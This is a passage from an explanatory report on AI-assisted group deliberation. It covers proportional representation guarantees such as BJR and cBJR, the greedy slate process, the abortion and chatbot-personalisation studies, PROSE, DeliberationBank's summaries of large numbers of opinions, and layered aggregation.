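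The number r sets how many people a statement has to satisfy. If r is 20, a statement's score is the lowest rating among the 20 people who like it most. A larger r favours milder statements that many people can accept over pointed ones that a few love.

Because the proof is separate from the measurements, it does not depend on any particular model, and researchers who replace GPT-4o with a newer model need to repeat only the measurements. However, the proof applies to a real slate only if the model's answers match the ideal ones, and finding the best of all possible statements is much harder than predicting a rating.

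### Balanced justified representation

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation (BJR). If n people share a slate of k statements, each statement should stand for n/k of them. A slate satisfies BJR if there is a way to assign each person to one statement, with equal numbers at each (give or take one), that leaves no coalition with a justified complaint. A coalition S has a justified complaint if some statement α and some rating θ (theta) meet all these conditions:

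- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every person i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S

Here uᵢ is person i's utility and ω(i) is the statement assigned to that person. A group large enough to fill one place on the slate has a complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level and rate their own assigned statements below it.

Suppose six people share a slate of three statements, so each statement stands for two people. They would rate four possible statements like this, from 0 to 6:

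| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Statement C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Statement D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A slate of A, C and D violates BJR, even though it has something for each side and a compromise. Only two of the first four people can be assigned A, and the other two must be assigned C or D, which they rate at 3 or lower. Whichever two they are, both rate B at 4 or higher, so they have a justified complaint. With a slate of A, B and C, nobody has a justified complaint.

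Fish and colleagues show that if θ were dropped, and a complaint upheld whenever everyone in a large enough coalition preferred another statement to their own, there might be no slate that passes. In their counterexample, three people's preferences form a cycle like those that cause problems for majority voting, and another three have a separate cycle over different statements. Any slate of three statements has at most one statement for at least one of these trios, and two members of that trio will always prefer a different one.

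The common threshold avoids this problem but, like adding up ratings, assumes everyone uses the scale the same way. Stretching the scale identically for everyone does not affect BJR, because it depends only on which ratings are higher.

BJR also protects only groups that are both large and united. With 100 people and five statements, a group of 19 has no claim to a statement, however strongly its members agree. BJR treats preferences as fixed. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), work on such tools has yet to explore how people learn, persuade each other and manage conflicting preferences.

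### The greedy process

Fish and colleagues' procedure fills the slate one place at a time. With 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. Put all 100 people in a pool.
2. Use a generative query to find the statement with the greatest 20th-highest rating among the people in the pool, and add it to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 people in the pool who rate that statement highest. Assign them to it and remove them from the pool.
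4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pool is empty.

In the six-person example, the process repeatedly picks the statement with the greatest second-highest rating among the people remaining. A wins with 6, and persons 1 and 2 leave. Among the other four, B wins with 5, and persons 3 and 4 leave. C then beats D by 4 to 3 for the last pair. If the process had instead picked one statement to satisfy all six people, it would have chosen D.

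The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at the end some coalition has a justified complaint, because all its members would rate a statement α at θ or higher and all rate their own statement below θ. Consider the round in which the first member of the coalition left the pool. The whole coalition was still in the pool when that round began, so at least n/k people there would have rated α at θ or higher. The generative query returns the best statement available, so at least n/k people must also have rated the returned statement at θ or higher. The people who left in that round were those who rated it highest, and all of them rated it at θ or higher. One of them belonged to the coalition, which contradicts the assumption that all its members rate their own statement below θ.

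The order of the rounds matters to people with unusual views. The last 20 people get the statement that suits them best collectively, even if they have little in common except that they weren't chosen in earlier rounds. BJR allows this because it guarantees representation only to groups whose members agree on something.

### Why one prompt was not enough

Fish and colleagues first tried to answer each generative query with a single prompt containing everyone's opinions. In early tests with GPT-4, the result changed with the wording of the prompt and the order in which it listed people. The model also wrote much the same statement whether it had to satisfy a few people or many, and its statements for large groups were often bland. The researchers suspected that it was writing statements meant to please everyone.

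They found that the query combines two tasks. Someone has to find r people who could agree on a statement, and then write the statement. GPT-4o was good at the writing but poor at finding the people, so the working version leaves most of that search to conventional clustering:

1. GPT-4o summarises each person's answers as lists of their main points, specific details and relevant background, followed by a short overall summary. The summaries leave out people's ratings of the example statements, so that those examples do not influence the drafts.
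2. The system picks 50 of these listed points at random. GPT-4o rates how well each point fits each person, from 1 to 7.
3. The 50 ratings place each person at a point in a 50-dimensional space, where people with similar opinions lie close together. Standard clustering methods pick out groups of neighbours.
4. GPT-4o drafts a statement for each group.
5. Discriminative queries predict how everyone in the pool would rate each draft, and the system returns the draft with the greatest r-th highest predicted rating. Drafts from earlier rounds stay in the running.

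The drafting prompt instructs the model to aim to satisfy the least satisfied member of the group. The model must include what everyone agrees on, leave out fundamental disagreements, and write as one imaginary person who holds exactly those views. The prompt rules out phrases such as "Some users think", which would turn the text into a report on the group.

In an experiment with the earlier version, choosing the best draft from four sources gave better results than relying on any one source. In each of 50 runs, the researchers took 40 people at random and looked for a statement that would satisfy 20 of them. They compared drafts based on all 40 people, five random people, six like-minded people and one person. The drafts based on six like-minded people were the most reliable, but they beat the other three in only about a third of the runs.

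The participants never saw the drafts, so the same model predicted the ratings that decided these comparisons. Nobody can measure how far the winning draft falls short of the best possible statement, because that would require searching every possible statement. The evidence for the drafting step is therefore weaker than the evidence for the predictions, which Fish and colleagues could check against people's real ratings.

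### The abortion study

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues ran the whole process on abortion policy. They recruited 100 US residents through the survey platform Prolific and matched them to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though the sample was younger than the US population. The system generated five three-sentence statements from their answers.

Three of the five statements are in favour of legal abortion as a private healthcare decision. One is in favour of making it illegal in most cases. The last is against abortion as birth control, with exceptions for when the mother's life is in danger and for early in a pregnancy caused by rape or incest, and includes a call for better education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. This split fits the views of the 100 people surveyed. Before they saw any generated slate, about 60 had preferred one of two example statements in favour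 of legal abortion.

Another 100 people then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. They did the same for a comparison slate, which GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the survey answers.

| | Greedy process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who rated it "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
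| People who rated it "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated it below "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |

Of the 100 people, 84 put their assigned statement in the top two levels. Much of this success comes from the assignment. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74, and the 20 people assigned to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three in favour. A high score shows that nearly everyone could be assigned a statement that represented them, within the limit of 20 people per statement, but not that they liked the slate as a whole.

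### What the guarantee added

The single prompt scored nearly as high as the greedy process, though it offers no guarantee. It left 78 people in the top two levels, compared with 84 for the greedy process, and another sample of 100 might have closed that gap. The greedy process needed many more model calls and a good deal of engineering for an average gain of 0.16 points.

A better way to judge what the process added is to look for coalitions that prefer a statement from the other slate. Fish and colleagues looked for the largest coalition whose members all rated one statement from the other slate at some level and all rated their own statement below that level. In a group of 100 with five statements, such a coalition needs at least 20 members to violate BJR.

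For the greedy slate, the largest coalition had five people, who preferred a statement that abortion should be illegal in all cases. For the single-prompt slate, the largest had nine, who preferred one of the greedy slate's statements in favour of legal abortion. Neither coalition was large enough to violate BJR, but the single-prompt slate came closer to doing so.

The makeup of the two slates probably explains the difference:

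| Position | Greedy process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly legal | 3 statements | 2 statements |
| Intermediate | 1 statement | 1 statement |
| Illegal in most or all cases | 1 statement | 2 statements |

With a single prompt, GPT-4o covered the range of opinion but gave the two opposing sides equal space, although far more people supported legal abortion. The slate had only 40 places for these supporters, so some had to take a statement that suited them less well. But the prompt had asked only for five different beliefs with wide appeal, not a proportional slate, so better instructions might have removed some of the difference.

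The test can reveal a violation of BJR but cannot rule one out, because it included only five rival statements for each slate, while BJR covers every possible statement. The proof also applies to the people whose opinions went into the slate, not to the new sample that judged it. Fish and colleagues say they cannot conclusively determine whether either slate satisfies BJR.

The greedy process is therefore more useful as a safeguard against disproportionate slates than as a way to greatly improve average results. A single prompt may produce a proportional slate, but it doesn't guarantee one.

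### The earlier study of chatbot personalisation

Fish and colleagues had already tested an earlier version in November 2023, with a grant from OpenAI, on the question of how far chatbots should adapt their answers to each user. The 100 participants read background material, considered three scenarios and wrote about the trade-offs and the rules they would like to see. Each of the system's five statements had to name one important rule, justify it and give an example, so that chatbot developers could act on it.

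Another 100 people judged the slate, again with 20 assigned to each statement. Each group clearly preferred its own statement to the other four, which suggests the slate captured real differences of opinion. Only seven people felt relatively badly represented. Four did not trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all available data could outweigh the privacy risks. Under BJR, seven people with such different objections would not be entitled to a statement of their own.

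### A budget of words

The original process fixes the number of statements but doesn't control their length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number with a total word budget, which the process can divide among any number of statements. Each person controls an equal share of the budget. With 80 people and 160 words, each controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters.

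In cBJR, the budgeted version of BJR, a coalition needs at least c(α) × n / B members, rounded up, to have a justified complaint, where c(α) is the length of the statement they want and B is the word budget. The balance condition scales with length in the same way, so a statement twice as long must represent twice as many people.

Boehmer and colleagues use an example to show why a slate should give each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. The budget is 100 words, and ten words are enough to satisfy either side completely. If people on the same side could all count the same statement as their own, a slate with one ten-word statement for each side would satisfy everyone. But a reader who saw two statements of equal length might think the group was evenly split. Under cBJR, the majority's statements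 must fill 90 of the 100 words.

The rule works well if the nine people have more to add than the one. Otherwise, the process fills their 90 words with repetition. Something similar happened in the abortion study, where people gave the three statements in favour of legal abortion very similar ratings. An organiser could convey the same information by printing one of the three with the number of people it represents.

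### When the answers are imperfect

The other change concerns errors. The original proof assumes perfect queries and offers nothing if they are slightly wrong. Boehmer and colleagues describe the possible errors with four numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| β (beta) | The most by which a predicted rating can be wrong | 0 |
| γ (gamma) | The share of the possible supporters that a generated statement is sure to attract | 1 |
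| δ (delta) | How far those supporters' ratings can fall below the requested level | 0 |
| μ (mu) | The share of the word limit that the model effectively uses when it looks for a statement | 1 |

They included μ because GPT-4o often wrote less than the word limit allowed, and so could miss good statements that needed the full length.

Their process starts at the highest rating level and looks for a statement with enough supporters at that level to pay for its length. If it finds one, it adds the statement and removes the people who paid. When it can find no more, it lowers the level and tries again. They prove that the resulting slate satisfies a weaker form of cBJR. A coalition can still have a justified complaint, but only if both of these are true:

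- It is at least 1/(γμ) times as large as cBJR would normally require.
- Its members all rate their own statement more than 2β + δ points below the level at which they would all rate the alternative.

Suppose predictions can be off by one point, statements can fall one point short of the requested level, and γ and μ are both 0.8. With 80 people and 160 words, a group that wants a 20-word statement then needs 16 members instead of ten. If its members would all rate that statement at 6, they have a complaint only if they all rate their own below 3.

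Prediction errors count twice because the predicted ratings can be too low for one statement and too high for a worse one. If people would rate a statement at 6 but the predictions are a point too low, the process does not detect its support until it has lowered the level to 5. It may then assign those people to a different statement that is also predicted at 5 but that they would rate at 4, two points below the first.

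Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings when queries are this inaccurate, and that the increase in coalition size is close to the best possible. The process can be run without knowing how large the errors are.

To work out what the theorem guarantees for a particular slate, one has to know β. The average error that Fish and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, 0.93 points, cannot be used as β, because β has to cover the worst prediction for any person and any statement. If the worst prediction on a six-point scale is off by two points and δ is 1, the permitted loss is five points. That is the full distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

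In simulations, fairly small errors were enough to violate cBJR, but the violations were on average much milder than the theorem allows. The researchers created 100 artificial groups of 60 people, for which they could calculate the perfect answers and then add random errors. Without errors, the most thorough version of the process never violated cBJR. When predictions were up to one point off and the other kinds of error were moderate, 45 of the 100 slates violated it. When the errors were about twice as large, all 100 did.

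### PROSE

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) implements this process in practice. It needs only a word budget and some text from each person, not example ratings. It uses GPT-4o for both kinds of query.

Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models gave high ratings to short, generic statements. PROSE therefore predicts two scores from 1 to 6, one for how much the person would agree and one for how many of the person's specific points the statement includes. It subtracts up to one point for missing detail, so a statement that the person would fully agree with but that contains none of their specific points gets a final score of 5 instead of 6.

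The researchers tested PROSE on four sets of texts. Three contained 80 patient reviews each, two of them about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug, and the fourth contained suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green. They compared it with four other methods:

- **Single prompt without data:** GPT-4o receives only the topic and the word limit.
- **Single prompt with data:** GPT-4o also receives everyone's text.
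- **Clustering:** an algorithm groups similar people, and GPT-4o writes a statement for each group, with a word limit that depends on the size of the group.
- **Five statements:** PROSE writes five statements of any length, as in the original approach.

Both single prompts included an instruction to make the length of each opinion match how common it was. GPT-4o, given a separate prompt, then scored from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement captured their view; the people who had written the texts did not do the scoring. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of 100 other statements, all drafted while PROSE was running, that would give some coalition a justified complaint.

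| Method | Birth control, even spread of ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with data | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
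| Single prompt without data | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the best score and the fewest complaints every time, and its advantage over a single prompt was larger than in the abortion study. The comparison favoured the single prompts, because the researchers assigned people to those statements using the final scores, while PROSE used its own predictions. On the weight-loss reviews, though, its lead in average score over two of the methods was not statistically significant.

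The five-statement version did worse, even though its slates were two to three times as long. Five statements were too few to cover every view, so some people were left with a statement that hardly fitted them. A word budget avoids having to guess the right number of statements in advance.

Under these scores and PROSE's own assignment of people, none of the PROSE slates met the exact cBJR standard, which a single justified complaint violates. PROSE reduced the number of violations but did not eliminate them, as expected, since its guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes.

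Its slates can also be hard to read, even though the statements fit the people they represent. One of the birth control slates has 14 statements. Two make the same point about side effects that settle down, and another is just the word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues trace this to the way the process lowers its rating level. A detailed statement may narrowly miss the support it needs at a high level. A shorter statement then wins over a few of its supporters and removes them from the pool, so the detailed statement has too few left when the level drops. The same thing then happens again at the lower level.

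### Choosing from simulated answers

PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes to produce each slate, which is quick for a public consultation but far too slow for a chatbot that has to answer a contentious question immediately. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* that generative queries take many model calls, and they propose choosing from simulated people's answers instead of drafting statements for groups.

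In one version, every simulated person answers the question and a program selects, say, ten of the 1,000 answers. Each person starts with an equal budget, and the program gradually lowers the rating a person must give an answer to count as its supporter. It selects an answer as soon as its supporters' remaining budgets add up to the amount needed for a place. Running 1,000 simulations is still slow, so a faster version predicts where each person's views lie and then simulates only the ten people it selects.

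Unlike BJR, the standard Kraiczy and colleagues use does not assign each person to a single statement. A group with 30 percent of the people has a claim to three of the ten places. If all its members would give some unselected answer at least a certain rating, at least three of the selected answers must reach that rating for at least one member.

On political questions from Remesh and personal dilemmas from Reddit, their method met this standard more often than ordinary clustering or random selection. The tests measured how well the ten answers represented the simulated people, because the researchers had no ratings from the real participants.

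## How many people have been aggregated, and what limits the number

Most of these systems have combined the views of a few dozen people or fewer. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models on summarising up to 1,000 written opinions at once.

| Study | People per aggregation | Participants in total | Input | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterschoot and colleagues, voting rules | 2, 4 or 8 | None | Ratings | Simulated |
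| Habermas Machine experiments | Up to 5 | 5,734 | Written opinions, critiques and rankings | Real |
| *Habermolt* | 17 on average | 159 AI agents | Opinions that agents wrote for their users | Real users, represented by agents |
| Chooi and colleagues, main test | 20, drawn from 100 | None | AI-written statements and rankings | Simulated |
| Boehmer and colleagues, PROSE | 41 or 80 | At most 281 | Drug reviews and suggestions for a city | Real texts |
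| Fish and colleagues, abortion | 100 | 200 | Survey answers and ratings | Real |
| Gudiño and colleagues | 267 | 267 | Choices between two proposals | Real, with some choices predicted |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Up to 300, or 1,000 for two questions | 7,500, plus 2,000 for the tests with 1,000 opinions | Written opinions | Real |
| Gelauff, Polis conversations | Median 332, largest 33,421 | 113,628 | Votes on short statements | Real |

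The Habermas Machine project involved 5,734 people, but the system combined at most five people's opinions at a time. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence of how it would perform with 50 people.

Polis handles by far the largest groups, including one of 33,421 people, but its software compares votes, so no language model has to read the participants' opinions. On *Habermolt*, a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, the number of agents may be far larger than the number of independent views. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase.

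### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* presents DeliberationBank, a dataset of opinions on ten questions. Five questions asked people to take a side, for example on whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion, and nobody answered more than one question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions, which varied in size.

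Another 4,500 people judged these summaries, six to each. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. None of the judges had written the original opinions, so a low score for representation could mean that the model had left out the judge's view or that nobody in the sample held it.

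The researchers used 80 percent of the judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary. They tested it on the other 20 percent using rank correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores are in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Judge | Representation | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
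| DeliberationJudge | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 with five worked examples | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| DeliberationJudge on two new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

DeliberationJudge did better than GPT-5, but its predictions for individuals were still rough and were much worse on questions it had not been trained on. Its scores are more useful as averages over many opinions on the original ten questions.

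In the main test, 18 models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion the model had read. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Mini had the highest average, 0.62, and Qwen3-0.6B the lowest, 0.55. That gap is small for a leading model of 2025 and one with only 0.6 billion parameters, which may be partly because the judge is poor at telling good summaries from weak ones. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

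Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off, so summaries of 300 opinions represented people about as well on average as summaries of 100. The researchers conclude that the models failed to make use of the larger sets. But scores could also have levelled off because the first 100 people had already expressed most of the common views, leaving the next 200 little to add that a short summary could include.

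### Minority views in large summaries

An average can stay the same while some people are consistently left out. To check for this, the DeliberationBank researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country.

Every model represented the people who answered yes less well than it represented the others. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs, or roughly 0.6 points on the five-point rating scale, and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.2 points.

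The researchers also used a program to find the tenth of opinions with the most unusual content. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For the same number of randomly chosen opinions, the gap was at most 0.002, so the minority's small size did not explain the result.

Fewer than 10 percent of the people in these two minorities were in both. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something fairly common, often in uncertain language. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha. A summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out an opinion like this, so a lower score for unusual content is not always a fault.

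The researchers measured the gap only at 300 and 1,000 opinions, and unusual opinions scored lower at both sizes. At 300, the average gap across all ten questions was 0.036, about the same as the gaps at 1,000 for the two questions tested. The study therefore does not establish that minorities lose more as groups grow, and the researchers did not test groups of five or 50 for comparison.

The prompt also asked only for an overall summary, with percentages instead of numbers of people, and did not mention minority views. The models wrote one text without choosing among several drafts. The results are therefore evidence against simply asking a model for a summary, but the study did not test systems that apply a voting rule or write a slate.

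Choosing which opinions the model reads may help. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026), a program classified the opinions and then selected a small sample that kept their overall distribution. The model had much less text to read, and its summaries reflected the range of opinion more accurately, with less emphasis on the majority.

### Context windows

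Context windows used to be a serious limit. If 1,000 people each wrote 200 words, the maximum length in the Habermas Machine, their opinions would come to about 270,000 tokens. GPT-4o can take in 128,000. The version of GPT-4 that Fish and colleagues first used could take in only 32,000, so they had to summarise each participant's answers to fit 100 people into a prompt. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the largest context windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2024, and think they may eventually stop being a limit.

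A model may use a long prompt poorly even when it fits in the context window, as the Oolong benchmark found. For example, it might pay more attention to opinions in certain parts of the list. DeliberationBank tested this with two models and lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, and found no consistent effect of position.

Fish and colleagues' system drafted statements from at most 20 people at a time because GPT-4o was poor at finding people who could agree. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) attributes this limit to the context window, but GPT-4o's window was large enough for all 100 participants.

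The same paper argues that the Habermas Machine cannot handle larger groups, on the mistaken premise that it needs a separately trained reward model for each participant. The machine uses one reward model for everybody and gives it each person's opinion as input. With 16 candidate statements, an extra participant adds 16 predictions but no training.

### When each query covers only part of the group

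Fish and colleagues also studied the limits mathematically, asking whether a process can guarantee balanced justified representation (BJR) if each generative query can include only some of the people. BJR means that the slate ignores no group large and united enough to deserve a statement. The proofs assume that the model answers every query perfectly, so a better model would not remove these limits.

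With n people and k statements, no process can guarantee BJR if its generative queries include at most this many people:

(n / k) × (1 − 1/k)

For 100 people and five statements, the limit is 20 × 0.8 = 16 people per query. To prove it, Fish and colleagues imagine one popular statement that all 100 people like and, for every possible set of up to 16 people, a niche statement that only they like. Whichever 16 people a query includes, they like their niche statement as much as the popular one, so the query may return a niche statement every time.

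Five niche statements can satisfy at most 5 × 16 = 80 people. At least 20 others like nothing on the slate but all like the popular statement, and 20 people are just enough to have a justified complaint. Running more queries or predicting everyone's ratings perfectly does not help, because the process never finds the popular statement and so never queries anyone about it.

Queries that each include 20 people are enough in principle, because the process could try every possible group of 20. But 100 people can form more than 500 billion billion such groups.

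Fish and colleagues prove that larger queries do not always avoid this problem. If each query includes an eighth of the population, any process that guarantees BJR needs at least (2/k) × e^(n/(12k)) generative queries. For a slate of ten statements, that means more than 800 queries for 1,000 people and about 3 × 10³⁵ for 10,000 people.

In the proof, popular statements are hidden among niche ones. With 1,000 people and ten statements, there are five popular statements, each liked by a different random fifth of the population, and niche statements that 50 people like. A query about 125 people includes an average of 25 supporters of each popular statement. A popular statement beats the niche ones only if the query includes more than 50 of its supporters, which becomes much less likely as the population grows.

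For 100 people and five statements, the first result rules out a guarantee because an eighth of 100 is fewer than 16. The number of queries would not be an obstacle, since the formula gives only about two.

### Random samples and the complexity of opinions

Both proofs depend on implausibly many niche statements. Real opinions have more structure, since people who agree on one statement tend to agree on similar ones. Fish and colleagues measure this structure with the VC dimension, a standard quantity in learning theory.

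The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people in which statements can single out every subset. A statement singles out a subset if everyone in it rates the statement at or above a certain level and everyone else in the set rates it below that level.

Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people prefer statements close to their own position. With two people, there can be statements that suit both, either one alone, or neither. With three, no statement can suit the two at the ends without also suiting the one in the middle. The VC dimension is therefore 2. If opinions vary in three dimensions, such as social, economic and religious views, the VC dimension is 4.

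When the VC dimension is finite, a process based on random samples can satisfy BJR with high probability. With a million people and five statements, it repeats these steps five times:

1. Draw a random sample of the whole population and keep the people who have not yet been assigned a statement.
2. Use a generative query to find the statement that best satisfies a number of them equal to 19 percent of the full sample.
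3. Use discriminative queries to find the 180,000 unassigned people who rate this statement highest, and assign them to it.

The figures are slightly below a fifth to allow for sampling error. After five rounds, 100,000 people are left, too few to form the 200,000-person coalition needed for a justified complaint. The process then divides the remaining people among the statements.

The sample must contain this many people:

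16 × C × k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

Here d is the VC dimension, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and C is a constant whose value Fish and colleagues do not give. The formula does not include population size, so in principle a sample of the same size would work for a large city or a whole country.

The fourth power arises because the proof requires a sampling error of at most 1/(4k²), which is one percentage point for five statements. An ordinary poll needs about 9,600 people for a one-point margin on a single question, and the proof needs that margin to hold for every possible statement in every round.

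The table shows the sample sizes for a VC dimension of 4 and a 5 percent chance of failure, assuming C is 1. The steps in the proof imply a much larger C, so these sample sizes are optimistic.

| Statements on the slate | Permitted sampling error | People in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 points | About 10,500 |
| 5 | 1 point | About 86,000 |
| 10 | 0.25 points | About 1.5 million |

The process uses everyone if the population is no more than twice the sample size. With five statements, the sample size is about 86,000, so sampling would help only above about 172,000 people. Even then, 86,000 opinions of 200 words each would total about 17 million words, far too many for one prompt.

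The VC dimension could also be much higher than 4. Fish and colleagues calculate that it is at most about 20 per word, or about 1,000 for a 50-word statement. At 1,000, the sample for a five-statement slate would be about 10 million people.

Sampling also applies only to the generative queries. Step 3 still needs a prediction for everyone who remains, which is about 3.2 million predictions in the example. In principle, the theorem removes population size as a barrier, but it would not save any work for a city consulting a few thousand people.

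### Bland statements in large groups

A single statement that has to satisfy everyone also tends to lose its specific proposals as the group grows. If 95 percent of a population would accept a specific proposal, five people chosen at random will all accept it 77 percent of the time, but 100 people will all accept it only 0.6 percent of the time. Choosing the statement with the widest support, without requiring unanimity, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

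*Habermolt* tests this tension by comparing ten ways of producing a single statement for each of ten deliberations on the platform. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each statement with a plain summary and decided which better represented each user. They also rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on each statement.

| Method | Preferred to plain summary (GPT) | Preferred to plain summary (Claude) | Ease of acting on it (GPT) | Ease of acting on it (Claude) |
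|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write statements and vote with the Schulze rule | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One prompt that asks for specific proposals | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that a statement can be widely representative or easy to act on, but not fully both. How much these goals conflict depends on which judge is right. Asking for specific proposals made the statement much less representative by GPT's ratings, but only slightly less by Claude's. The test did not compare groups of different sizes, so it cannot show whether the conflict gets worse as more people join.

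The researchers suggest that a model could rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. The group would then need to vote again, because its members had approved only the vaguer version.

### Merging small groups in layers

Tessler and colleagues propose a way to include many people while keeping each group small. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine finds a common statement for each table, combines these statements ten at a time, and then combines the ten results. This takes 111 aggregations of ten texts each.

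The main advantage is that people can check the intermediate results. A resident can read their table's statement, then the next one up, and see where a point disappeared. Finding an omission in a single summary of 1,000 opinions would be much harder. The general idea predates language models. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016) made a theoretical case for linking a series of small-group discussions, helped by the spread of video calls.

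However, each merge can lose some of the group's opinions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 residents hold a view and are spread evenly across tables of ten, so that each table has three of them. If every table's statement gives only the majority's position, the view disappears in the first merge. Smaller losses also compound. A view that keeps 80 percent of its weight at each merge has about 51 percent left after three.

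Aggregating in layers can also let a minority win. If a majority decides at every level, a side needs only six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, but an organiser who grouped people by neighbourhood or employer could produce it by accident.

From the second layer on, the machine would also be combining tables' statements instead of individual opinions. A table's statement may not show who disagreed with it or how strongly, so the reward model would have less information for predicting rankings. Organisers could avoid part of this problem by using layers only to draft statements. The reward model could then predict how all 1,000 residents would rank the final 16 drafts, which would take 16,000 predictions.

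The Habermas Machine experiments did not test aggregating opinions in layers, and Tessler and colleagues call for trials in real settings. The closest evidence comes from document summarisation and is mixed. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes earlier research in which summarising in layers worked well for scientific papers but made results worse for every other type of text tested. It suggests that layers may work when they follow meaningful divisions in the material.

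This might be a reason to seat like-minded people together in a consultation. Their table's statement would be more likely to preserve an unusual view, but seating them together would do less to build common ground between opponents.

Two other studies give reasons for caution. In *MODS* (2025), a GPT-4 system for summarising documents that disagreed about a question did better than a method that merged summaries in layers. A topic-by-topic version of the layered method cost much more to run. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes opinion smoothing, a common fault in which a summary reduces many different opinions to a single sentiment. If this happens at a table, the next layer cannot recover the differences from the table's statement.

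Repeated merging can also amplify hallucinations (claims with no basis in the original texts), according to research by Ou and Lapata cited in *SPD-RAG* (2026). Ou and Lapata propose replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the originals. At each merge in a layered consultation, the model would go back to what residents wrote instead of relying only on the statements from the layer below.

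## What dependence on proprietary models prevents

Most systems that write group statements or slates run on models that outsiders cannot download. This table shows what each research team has made public, according to the papers and later researchers who used the material.

| System | Model | Model weights | Prompts and code | Model's training data | Participants' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
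| Habermas Machine | Chinchilla, fine-tuned | Withheld | Code for a version that prompts an ordinary model | Withheld | Public |
| Fish and colleagues, chatbots (2023) | GPT-4 base model | Withheld | Prompts in the paper | Withheld | Public |
| Fish and colleagues, abortion (2024) | GPT-4o | Withheld | Prompts in the paper | Withheld | Public |
| PROSE | GPT-4o | Withheld | Public | Withheld | Drug reviews and comments from a Polis conversation |
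| Blair and Larson | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Public | Public | Withheld | Reused from the Habermas Machine and Fish and colleagues |
| DeliberationBank | 18 models | Public for 10 of the 18 | Promised on publication | Withheld | Promised on publication |

Researchers can reuse the Habermas Machine's published data without its models. According to a third-party description, *Habermas Machine Dataset*, the files include participants' comparisons of candidate statements and their final rankings. Anyone with the rankings can reapply the Schulze rule or try another, and Chooi and colleagues used them to compare several rules. But nobody outside Google DeepMind can have the original system write a new statement for the same group, because the company never released Chinchilla.

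### Retired and changed models

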